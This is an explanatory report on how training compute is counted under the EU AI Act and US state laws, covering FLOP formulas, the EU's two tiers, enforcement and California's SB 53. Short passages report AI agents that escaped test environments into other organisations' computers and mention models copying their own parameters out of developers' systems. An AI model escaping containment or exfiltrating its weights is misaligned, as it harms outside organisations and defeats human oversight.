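- by active parameters: 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13) ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP
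- by total parameters: 6 × 10^12 × (1.55 × 10^13) ≈ 9 × 10^25 FLOP

The EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP lies between these two results. The first is correct because the Act measures the computation a developer used, and the second includes operations the chips never performed. Kimi K2's pretraining compute is therefore about a third of the threshold. The guidelines define P in their version of the formula as the total number of parameters. They restrict the formula to dense models, for which that definition is correct, but a developer who overlooked the restriction would get a result about 31 times too high for Kimi K2. The guidelines have no separate formula for mixture-of-experts models, but their general method, multiplying the number of passes by the number of operations in each pass, gives the right answer if the developer counts the operations correctly.

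Moonshot's later model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active parameters. A model of that size reaches 10^25 FLOP after training on about 16 trillion tokens, only half a trillion more than Kimi K2 was trained on.

Outsiders usually know neither count for closed models. The factual-recall method described earlier estimates the total, but not very precisely. Li tested four versions of Kimi with 1 trillion parameters each and got estimates from 682 billion to 1.4 trillion. Even an exact total would not be enough to calculate the compute, because models with the same total can have very different active counts.

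### Counting from the chips

A developer can also work from the hardware, without knowing anything about the model's design. The Commission's formula for this is

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, not parameters. L is the time in seconds for which they ran, H is each chip's top speed in operations per second, and U is utilisation, the share of that top speed the chips reached on average. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 100 days, each with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second, at 40% utilisation. One hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the calculation is

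10^4 × (8.64 × 10^6) × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP

That is more than three times the EU's systemic-risk threshold and about a third of California's 10^26.

Developers know the number of chips and the running time from their logs or cloud bills. Utilisation is usually the least certain figure, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. In this example, a utilisation of 30% would give 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP and 50% would give 4.3 × 10^25. The assumed utilisation matters more near a threshold. For its model B, the Commission assumed 50% and got just over 10^23 FLOP. The model would have been under the threshold it helped to justify if the Commission had assumed anything below about 46%.

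The developer also has to use the chip's top speed for the number format it trained in, because chips perform more operations per second when they work with less precise numbers. For the NVIDIA H100 chips that trained model H, the Commission used 989 trillion operations a second, close to the round figure in the example above.

The 6ND rule and a count based on chip use can give different answers for the same training run even when every input is right. To save memory, developers often discard the intermediate results of the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the total from 6 operations per parameter per token to about 8. The Commission lets developers leave out this repeated work, which the 6ND rule never included. A developer who starts from the chips has to subtract it or use a utilisation figure that includes only useful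 arithmetic. Chip logs also include restarts, tests and abandoned stretches of training.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no technical mechanism under the AI Act or the 2023 order that lets regulators independently verify that a developer's figure is accurate or that the developer has disclosed all the relevant runs.

### What the EU and California include

Both methods explain how to count operations but not which ones to include. Modern training has many stages besides pretraining, and Heim and Koessler (2024) called whether to count the later stages or only pretraining an important question. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) notes that Biden's order had no rule on fine-tuning, so it was unclear whether fine-tuning counted toward the 10^26-operation threshold.

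The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training. Under Recital 111, this includes activities meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material produced by a model). The European Commission turned this into detailed rules. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers the subject in one sentence, which counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" by the developer.

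| Item | EU guidelines, for the 10^25 threshold | SB 53, for the 10^26 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data | Counts, unless the data is public | No rule |
| Failed runs and experiments | Do not count if people only learned lessons from them | No rule |
| Merged models | The compute behind all the merged weights counts | No rule |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Does not count | No rule |
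| Low-precision arithmetic | Every operation counts the same | Integer and floating-point operations count; no rule on precision |
| Permitted error | 30% of the reported estimate | None stated |

The EU column applies only to the systemic-risk threshold. For the lower threshold of 10^23, developers count only the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters.

The two counts can differ greatly when a developer trains a model on synthetic data. Suppose a company uses a dense model with 100 billion parameters to generate 10 trillion tokens, keeps the best tenth, and trains a new model with 10 billion parameters on them. Generating the tokens takes only forward passes, at 2 operations per parameter per token, for a total of 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Training on the remaining trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP. For the 10^25 threshold, the company must count both, including the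 compute used to generate the rejected text. For the 10^23 threshold, it counts only the 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the threshold. The first count is more than thirty times the second.

If the company made the synthetic text public, it could leave the 2 × 10^24 operations out of both totals. The Commission's reason is that developers who collect text from the internet may be unable to tell which of it is synthetic. But the exclusion as written also seems to cover a developer that generated the text itself and knows exactly how much compute that took. In California, it is unclear whether computing "for the original training run" includes preparing the data, though the more natural reading is that it does not.

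Reinforcement learning uses compute to generate text as well as to train, because the model writes the attempts that it then learns from. Writing a token takes 2 operations per active parameter, and training on it takes 6. The 2 operations are used even if the developer discards the attempt. The Commission's rules do not specifically mention these attempts, but the attempts fit its description of non-public synthetic data, so a developer should probably count the compute used to write them. SB 53 mentions reinforcement learning but does not specify whether this includes writing the attempts or only training on them.

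The Commission excludes the compute used to train a reward model, which scores the attempts of the model being trained, even if the two are the same model. This seems to conflict with its general rule that anything directly updating the model's parameters counts. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on two open-weight models, describes using the model being trained as its own reward model, and training it to judge and to perform tasks at the same time. The Commission's guidelines do not explain how to divide the compute in such a case.

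If a company abandons a training run and starts again from nothing, the Commission does not count the abandoned run's compute, because the final model gains only from what the staff learned. If the company instead starts the next run from the abandoned model's parameters, the compute used to train them does count. The phrase "original training run" in SB 53 suggests a similar result, though the definition does not address failed runs.

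The guidelines treat merging and distillation differently, which is harder to defend. Developers often train several specialist models, in mathematics or coding for example, and then combine them. If they merge the specialists by combining their parameters arithmetically, they must include the compute that went into each one, although the pretraining the specialists share presumably counts only once. If they instead use distillation, where the specialists serve as teachers and a single model is trained to imitate them, the compute used to train the specialists does not count. K2-Horizon's developers merged two specialists to make their smallest model and then refined the result by distillation from several teachers. DeepSeek used more than ten teachers and relied mainly on distillation. Two companies could spend the same compute on the same specialists, end up with similar models and report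 different totals.

Developers increasingly train with low-precision numbers, which take up less memory and let chips work faster. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compares ways to pretrain models with 4-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. A 4-bit multiplication takes a chip much less work than a 16-bit one, so a developer might argue that it should count as less than a full operation. The Commission rules this out. Its approach is simple and hard to manipulate, but as developers move to lower precision, the same number of operations takes less time and money. SB 53 has no explicit rule on precision, but it covers integer as well as floating-point operations, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by training with integers.

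The Commission accepts any estimation method if, in the developer's best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A developer could therefore report, in good faith, slightly less than 10^25 FLOP for a model that actually took almost 1.3 × 10^25. According to Heim and Koessler, training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, so a 30% error equals roughly ten weeks of growth. The Commission also wants the figure in a notification to have two significant digits, as in 2.3 × 10^25, which implies more precision than the 30% margin supports.

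Under the guidelines, developers estimate a model's total training compute before they begin the main pretraining run and notify the Commission within two weeks if they expect it to exceed 10^25 operations. If they expect to stay below that threshold, they must keep monitoring the total, because their own later work on the model counts as part of the same model, even after release. A different rule applies when another company modifies the model. In California, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run for which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations.

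### A model just below the EU threshold

The larger of DeepSeek's two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, is close enough to 10^25 for these details to matter. It has 1.6 trillion total parameters and 49 billion active ones, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 33 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, that gives

6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3.3 × 10^13) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

which is 97% of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The published inputs are rounded, but the result stays below 10^25 even if both true figures are at the top of their rounding range. Only about 3 × 10^23 FLOP more would take the model over the line, and the calculation so far leaves out several things.

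One is attention. DeepSeek began training with texts of about 4,000 tokens. For an ordinary transformer with this model's 61 layers and width of 7,168, Kaplan and colleagues' second term would add almost 4% at that length, bringing the total to about 10.05 × 10^24. The real figure could be lower, because DeepSeek's attention layers compress the earlier text, or higher, because the company lengthened the training texts in stages to a million tokens.

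Post-training could also make up the difference. In the final distillation stage, the model generated text, the teachers assessed it token by token, and the training algorithm adjusted the model to match them. Generating a token and training on it takes about 8 operations per active parameter, so about 760 billion tokens would be enough to cross the threshold. The teachers' forward passes may also count, which would raise the total, since the Commission excludes only the compute used to *train* teachers. If DeepSeek had merged its specialists instead of distilling them, all of their fine-tuning and reinforcement learning would count as well.

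DeepSeek also had trouble with instability during training. When the model's error suddenly jumped, the company returned to an earlier saved version and continued from there. The discarded parameter updates contributed nothing to the finished model, so they probably do not count under the Commission's general rule. However, a calculation based on chip time would include the compute used for them unless DeepSeek subtracted it.

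Adjusting for numerical precision could change the total much more, but the Commission's rule that all operations count equally prevents this. DeepSeek trained with 8-bit numbers, and with 4-bit numbers for some parts of the model. When it compares the compute needed to run its models, it converts operations into "equivalent FP8 FLOPs" to make different precisions comparable. If a developer could similarly count an 8-bit training operation as half of a 16-bit one, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's total would drop to roughly half of the EU threshold.

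An engineer at DeepSeek could therefore estimate the model's training compute at 9.7 × 10^24 or 1.1 × 10^25 operations, and both estimates could be within 30% of the truth. The first would leave the model in the EU's ordinary tier unless the Commission decided otherwise, while the second would require a notification and bring the stricter duties. Both are about a tenth of California's 10^26 threshold, so the choice makes no difference there. The model would exceed that threshold only if someone used its total parameters in the formula, which gives 3.2 × 10^26.

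## The European Union's two tiers of general-purpose model

The EU's AI Act puts general-purpose models on the EU market in a lower tier, and those with systemic risk in an upper tier with stricter duties. A company or other body that develops a model and puts it on the market (a "provider" under the Act) has to work out first whether the model is general-purpose, and then whether it belongs in the upper tier. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, may fall just short of the systemic-risk threshold, but its training compute is nearly a hundred times the amount at which the European Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose.

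### How a model qualifies as general-purpose

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model by what it can do. The model must display "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and be suitable for building into a variety of other products. The definition mentions training on a large amount of data only as a typical feature, and it contains no numbers. It excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

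Providers could dispute what "competently" means. The European Commission thought it was not feasible to list the abilities and tasks that make a model general, so its guidelines of July 2025 rely on an "indicative criterion". A model meets it if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language (text or speech), or images or video from text. The Commission chose language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and in its view no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities. Image and video models usually have a narrower range of abilities, but the Commission included them because their output is varied.

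The Commission accepts that this test can be wrong in either direction. A model that passes is not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and a model that fails still counts as general-purpose if it is clearly general. Most of the guidelines' examples are narrow models trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold. Models that only transcribe speech, read text aloud or compose songs with lyrics pass both parts of the test because they generate language, but they are not general-purpose if they can do nothing else well. Models that only play chess or simulate the weather normally fail the second part.

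In two further examples, the guidelines treat models that sharpen images or fill in missing parts of them as passing the test because they generate images, although the test as written covers only images generated *from text*. Both kinds of model are too narrow to count as general-purpose anyway, but because of this inconsistency, the developer of a broader image-editing model could not be sure which version of the test applied.

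The Commission raised the threshold from the 10^22 FLOP in its consultation draft, so language models whose training compute falls between that figure and the final threshold are normally outside the Act's rules for general-purpose models. These include the smallest K2-Horizon model and the 3.8-billion-parameter model among the Commission's examples.

Raising the threshold from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP mattered most to developers with little money. Heim and Koessler's cost estimates imply that the computing for a final training run costs about $7,000 at the lower threshold and $70,000 at the higher one. Many university groups could afford $7,000. The Commission had non-commercial research models in mind, but the higher threshold applies to companies too.

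### Which models are on the EU market

The duties apply to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based and whether or not it charges for the model. A provider can do this by offering access over the internet, releasing the model for download, or building it into a chatbot or phone app. If a developer uploads a model to a public repository, the provider is the developer rather than the company running the repository.

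According to the guidelines, a company can also place a model on the market by using it only internally, if that use is essential for providing a product or service to others or affects the rights of people in the EU. A developer outside the EU can avoid becoming the provider by clearly stating that others may not distribute or use its model in the EU. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU anyway, that company becomes the provider.

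### How a model enters the upper tier

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model belongs in the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission interprets this as a standard that rises as the best models improve.

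The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, and the provider has to prove that it does not belong in the upper tier. Below that threshold there is no such presumption, but a model can still belong in the upper tier. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP that matched the best models of its day would have high-impact capabilities by definition, and under the guidelines the provider's duties would begin as soon as the model had those capabilities.

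It is less clear whether the provider of such a model would have to notify the Commission. Article 52 requires notification for any model with high-impact capabilities, but the Commission's guidelines currently recognise a duty to notify only when a model passes 10^25 FLOP or when someone makes a large enough modification to a model already in the upper tier. A provider could therefore have all the duties of the upper tier without the Commission knowing that the model belonged there.

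### Notifying the Commission and contesting the result

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and include its compute estimate and the method behind it. The European Commission's *Article 52* allows the provider to argue in the notification that, exceptionally, the model does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics.

The obvious argument for a provider to make is that its model is not among the most advanced. The European Commission expects evidence such as benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished, and strongly advises providers to add details of the model's design, data and expected use of tools. It also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. A provider therefore has a better case for a model with mediocre scores at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP than for one with similar scores at 10^26.

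A provider cannot get its model out of the upper tier by pointing to its safeguards, even if they make a very capable model safer. The Commission reasons that the model still poses the risks the safeguards are meant to control, and that the upper tier requires providers to manage those risks. Whether a model belongs in the upper tier is therefore a separate question from how well its provider manages the risks.

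The duties of the upper tier continue to apply while the Commission considers the provider's arguments. If the Commission accepts the arguments, those duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, the provider can see a draft decision and respond before it becomes final.

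The Act deals less well with models that were once among the best and have since fallen behind. If the Commission designated a model, its provider can request a reassessment after six months by giving new reasons. Article 52 has no such procedure for a model that entered the tier through the compute presumption, because the provider makes its arguments when it notifies the Commission. An outdated model could therefore stay in the upper tier until the Commission raises the threshold. Under the Frontier Model Forum's definition, by contrast, an outdated model leaves the category however dangerous it is.

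### Designating a model below the threshold

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. Either way, it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The first four criteria in Prighter's *Annex XIII* are the number of parameters; the quality or size of the training data; the training compute, or the cost, time or energy of training as a proxy for it; and the kinds of input and output the model handles.

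The later criteria concern what the model can do and how many people use it. The European Commission says that autonomy and tool use can be decisive for models that power AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions themselves. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

These criteria let the Commission designate models trained with little compute, such as one that is very good at hacking or one that many businesses depend on. But the annex does not specify how to weight the criteria, so the provider of a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP cannot calculate whether it is at risk of designation. The model must also be general-purpose, which rules out narrow models such as the drug-design model MegaSyn.

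### Has the Commission used these powers?

The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, which amends details of a law without a new vote on the whole law. The European Parliament or the member states' governments can block such an act. Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" change the threshold when necessary for it to reflect the state of the art. The law firm Pinsent Masons reads this as a statutory duty, but the duty is weak because the Commission mostly decides for itself when a change is necessary.

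The European Commission's official text of Article 51, consolidated on 27 July 2026, still sets the figure at 10^25.

It is unclear whether the Commission has designated a model or accepted a provider's arguments. Article 52 requires it to publish a list of the models in the upper tier, leaving out trade secrets. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), its announcement for 2 August, mentions neither a list nor a designation, but the Commission may have made such decisions without including them there. An early designation prompted by the 60-member scientific panel is unlikely because, according to the same announcement, the panel had only recently held its first meeting.

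### Duties in each tier and the open-source exemption

Providers of some open-source models are exempt from part of the lower tier. The table compares their duties with those of other providers.

| Duty | Lower tier | Lower tier, open-source | Upper tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
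| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave | No | No | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
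| Protect the model and its hardware from cyberattack | No | No | Yes |

Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission also counts serious security breaches, including cases where a model copies its own parameters out of the developer's systems.

The open-source exemption ends at the upper tier. For a provider outside the EU, moving a model from the lower tier to the upper one raises the number of duties in the table from two to ten if the model is open-source, and from five to ten if it is closed. The exact compute count therefore matters most to developers such as DeepSeek, if their licences qualify for the exemption.

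The exemption also makes that count harder to check. Other providers in the lower tier must keep technical documentation that covers the computing resources used in training, and the Commission can request it. Open-source providers don't have to keep this documentation. The Commission can still request information from them, and some, such as DeepSeek, have published enough for outsiders to make a good estimate.

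To qualify as open-source, a model must have a licence that lets people obtain, use, modify and redistribute it freely; being free to download is not enough. The exemption is not available if the licence allows only research or requires companies with more than a certain number of users to get separate permission. The licence may restrict dangerous uses if the restrictions are proportionate and treat users fairly. The provider must also publish the model's parameters and information about its design and use.

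To keep the exemption, the provider also cannot make money from access to the model. It would lose the exemption by charging commercial users, even if academics could use the model free, or by offering the model only on a website that carries paid advertisements. It can sell optional support. The Commission treats a demand for users' personal data like a charge, unless the data is used only to keep the model secure.

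The exemption has these conditions because a provider that publishes a model and its design has already disclosed much of the information the documentation is meant to provide. It may not have revealed what data it used, so the copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory.

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but providers of models on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, has the extra two years, but GPT-5, released a few days after the cut-off, does not.

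### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year the Commission had no power to punish breaches. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, get access to a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It acts through its AI Office, and national authorities cannot enforce these duties.

The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, supplies misleading information, refuses access to a model or ignores a required measure. The provider can respond to the preliminary findings before the Commission decides on a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can later cancel,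 reduce or increase it.

The European Commission says its first choice is "technical compliance dialogues" with providers rather than fines, and that it will use formal powers when dialogue is not sufficient. Most of the relevant providers have signed a voluntary code of practice, which they can use to demonstrate compliance. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, but Meta has not signed. Companies outside the code have to explain how they comply by other means and can expect more requests for information.

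The AI Office's limited staff is one reason to expect few cases. A Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts. Chloé Touzet of the research organisation SaferAI argued that the office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models, and that its first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

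The first test of these rules came in October 2026, when the Commission requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' computers. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

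The size thresholds may matter less in these cases than an exclusion for research. Article 2(8), in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes research, testing and development from the Act if done before a model goes on the market. Legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers incidents during tests. The exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but an agent that escapes from a closed test reaches the real world by accident, and it is doubtful that this counts as testing there.

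Two arguments support the Commission's position. Article 55 requires providers in the upper tier to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The guidelines treat a model's life as starting with its main pretraining run and require risk assessment throughout, but they cannot override an exclusion in the Act. The exclusion covers only activity before a model is on the EU market, so the Commission's case would be much stronger if the models involved were already on that market when the tests took place.

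### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that became law in July 2026, left the Act's two tiers almost unchanged. Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act keeps the 10^25 threshold, the procedure for contesting it, the duties in both tiers and the open-source exemption. The official text of Article 101 shows no amendment to the fines either.

The package's main delay is to the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which are products for sensitive uses such as hiring and law enforcement. These rules will now apply from December 2027 for most such systems, and from August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The powers over general-purpose models still began on 2 August 2026.

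The package changed who supervises products built on these models, but it did not move any model from one tier to the other. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) described the proposal as a further centralisation of enforcement. The AI Office now supervises AI systems from the same provider as the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and those built into very large online platforms and search engines. A company like OpenAI therefore has one regulator for both its models and its own products.

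### How much certainty the guidelines give

In its questions and answers on the guidelines, the European Commission says they "provide legal certainty to providers". It also says that they are not legally binding and that the 10^23 test is "not an absolute rule".

Some of the Commission's shorter explanations leave out these qualifications. Models "are considered GPAI" (general-purpose AI) if they exceed 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, according to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. The Commission's August 2025 press release, reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, uses the stronger phrase "defined as". Either text could lead a company to conclude wrongly that the rules cover its large transcription model, because it generates text, or that they don't cover its large image generator.

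The guidelines still matter a good deal in practice, because the Commission bases its enforcement on them. EU courts generally expect the Commission to follow its own published guidance unless it can justify departing from it. Because a fine requires intent or negligence, a provider that applied the test in good faith and kept a record of its reasoning would have a good defence.

That protection has limits. The Court of Justice could interpret Article 3(63) differently, and the Commission can amend or withdraw the guidelines. They also have no effect on other EU laws, including those on liability.

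How sure a provider can be of its model's classification depends mainly on the model. An ordinary chatbot model trained with 10^24 FLOP is almost certainly general-purpose, and a chess program is not. The test is least helpful for a capable language model somewhat below 10^23 FLOP, or for a transcription model that has also learned to translate and summarise. In both cases the answer depends on how many tasks the model can do competently, and the guidelines set no minimum number. The Commission has said it may use benchmarks for this in future. Publishing benchmarks with a minimum score would help these providers more than making the compute figure more precise.

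The 10^25 threshold gives firmer guidance because it is in the Act itself. A provider whose model exceeds it must notify the Commission, and the Commission cannot remove that duty by rewriting its guidelines. Providers have less certainty about a model below the threshold, which could still belong in the upper tier if it is as capable as the best models from other companies.

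## How 10^26 operations became the American definition of a frontier model

The American threshold of 10^26 operations began as a temporary figure in a presidential order, and three states have since written it into law. All three kept the same number, but the accompanying financial test and duties changed a great deal.

| Text | Training compute | Financial test |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, October 2023 (revoked) | More than 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None |
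| California SB 1047, 2024 (vetoed) | More than 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | More than 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million |
| California SB 53, September 2025 | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties only |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | More than 10^26 | Same as SB 53 |
| Illinois SB 315, July 2026 | More than 10^26 | Same as SB 53 |

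### A temporary figure in the 2023 order

President Biden's order used the Defense Production Act to collect information about powerful models. The act lets the federal government place demands on private companies for national defence. A company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model", or intended to, had to report its training plans, its red-teaming results, who held the model's parameters, and how it protected them.

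The order defined these models partly by parameter count and dangerous capabilities, but it told the Secretary of Commerce to set the technical conditions that would determine which models companies had to report, and to update them regularly. Until those conditions were set, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, according to the Federal Register text. That part of the order does not explain why the threshold was 10^26.

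The threshold probably covered no model that existed when it was set. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington research institute CSIS, cites a count by the research group Epoch AI. As of May 2026, Epoch listed three models above 10^26 operations, all released in 2025: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26. These are outside estimates, so the list may omit models whose developers reveal little about training.

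For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower and low enough to cover specialist models from university laboratories. None of the later texts in the table includes this lower threshold, and the three state laws exclude most models this narrow, regardless of size.

The order also covered hardware. Owners had to report any computing cluster with a fast internal network and a theoretical top speed of at least 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, a cluster at that threshold would perform 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold for models, in a million seconds, or about 12 days. At 40% utilisation, it would take about 29 days.

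By the time President Trump revoked the order, California legislators had already borrowed its number.

### SB 1047 and the cost of training

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It kept the order's 10^26 and required the training to cost more than $100 million as well. Under the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the developer estimates the cost itself, from average cloud prices when training starts, and the estimate has to be reasonable. (Fine-tuned models had lower thresholds of their own.)

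The cost test would probably have been harder to meet. At Heim and Koessler's price of about $70 million for 10^26 operations, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26, and the bill would not have covered a model trained with an amount of computing between those two figures. If the computing a dollar buys doubles every two years, $100 million buys 2.9 × 10^26 operations after two years and 5.7 × 10^26 after four. The bill would also have raised the $100 million threshold each year for inflation.

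A cost test therefore adjusts without new legislation, but only for changes in the price of computing. If better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with less computing, the computing threshold should fall, but this one would have kept rising as computing got cheaper.

SB 1047 placed heavy duties on developers. Before training a model, a developer needed security measures, a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and from 2026 it had to hire an independent auditor every year. The bill also placed duties on companies that rented out large computing clusters. If a violation led to serious harm, the developer faced a penalty of up to 10% of the model's training compute cost, and up to 30% for a repeat violation.

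Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting in his veto message to regulating models by size. He wrote that rules for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be equally dangerous or worse. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" performed by a large system, whether or not it was used in high-risk settings or with sensitive data.

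No change to the threshold could have answered both objections, because one was that the bill covered too few models and the other was that it covered too many harmless uses. Newsom was right that a size threshold misses small, specialised models, as MegaSyn had shown. His suggestion to consider how models are used is less convincing for the harms SB 1047 addressed. Rules for high-risk settings can protect people whose bank or employer uses AI to make decisions about them, but they do little to stop someone from using an ordinary chatbot to plan a biological attack, because that person isn't working in a regulated setting.

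Other critics thought the bill would go out of date. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), they argued that without a way to add measures other than compute, the bill could end up covering routine development while missing smaller models trained more efficiently. SB 1047 did allow California's Government Operations Agency to set a new compute threshold from January 2027, but the agency could not change the $100 million test. Even if it had cut the compute threshold to 10^25, the bill would not have covered any new model that cost less than $100 million to train.

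### What the Legislature cut from SB 53

After the veto, Newsom commissioned the expert report by Bommasani and colleagues, and Wiener drew on it to write a new bill, SB 53. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

SB 53 defines a frontier model by compute alone, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the bill Newsom had vetoed for focusing on size. Unlike that bill, it has no shutdown requirement and no ban on releasing risky models. It mostly requires developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk and to follow their own published plans. The Legislature did acknowledge the governor's first objection, finding at the start of the Act (in AGORA's copy) that foundation models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that more legislation may then be needed.

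The bill had been broader a few weeks earlier. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, lists what legislators removed or weakened to address opponents' concerns. Three of the changes affected who the law covers.

Legislators raised the revenue threshold for a "large frontier developer" from $100 million to $500 million. A developer with $300 million in revenue, for example, moved from the heavier duties to the lighter ones.

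SB 53 mostly excludes foundation models below the compute threshold. However, its whistleblower provisions define catastrophic risk in terms of foundation models, with no compute figure. An employee who manages safety risks at a frontier developer is therefore protected when reporting a danger from one of its smaller models. The developer is only "encouraged" to report incidents involving such models.

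The third change removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. That power was limited. CSIS quotes a clause from an earlier version about developers that had fewer resources or were well behind the frontier. If the Attorney General decided that these developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, the next step was a report to the Legislature with a proposal, and adding them to the definition of "large developer" would have required a new law.

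Legislators also dropped the independent audits due to start in 2030 and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They let developers send the state confidential summaries of risk assessments for models they use internally, instead of publishing the assessments. They also narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, a change that became important after AI agents broke into outside computers in 2026.

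The committee's analysis also shows that the legal definition of "frontier" is far from the ordinary meaning. It gives OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.0, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 as examples of modern frontier models. None of them is among the three models that Epoch put above 10^26, so if Epoch's list is right, the bill would not cover any of them.

The analysis also describes 10^26 as a number of operations *per second*, as CSIS does, although the laws count total operations.

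### How the revenue test works

SB 53 applies a revenue test to the developer, whereas SB 1047 applied a cost test to the model. The $500 million threshold covers the gross revenue of the developer and its affiliates in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it. Revenue from any business counts, so a supermarket chain's small AI laboratory would probably be a large frontier developer if it trained a big enough model. An investor's revenue counts only if the investor controls the developer.

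The test is easy to apply because companies already calculate their revenue and auditors often check it. It also keeps the heavier duties away from developers with little income. But a start-up can raise billions of dollars and train one of the world's most capable models before it earns much. Such a company would have only the lighter duties until the year after its revenue passed $500 million. Bommasani and colleagues had warned against sorting developers by general business measures, but the Legislature used one for its upper tier.

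The tier also determines who can be fined. SB 53's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. A smaller frontier developer must still report a critical safety incident, but it can't be fined under that clause for failing to do so. Its employees can sue if it retaliates against them for reporting a danger. The penalty is modest even for a large developer. A company with revenue just over $500 million risks a fine of up to about 0.2% of its revenue per violation, whereas the EU could fine a company of that size about €15 million.

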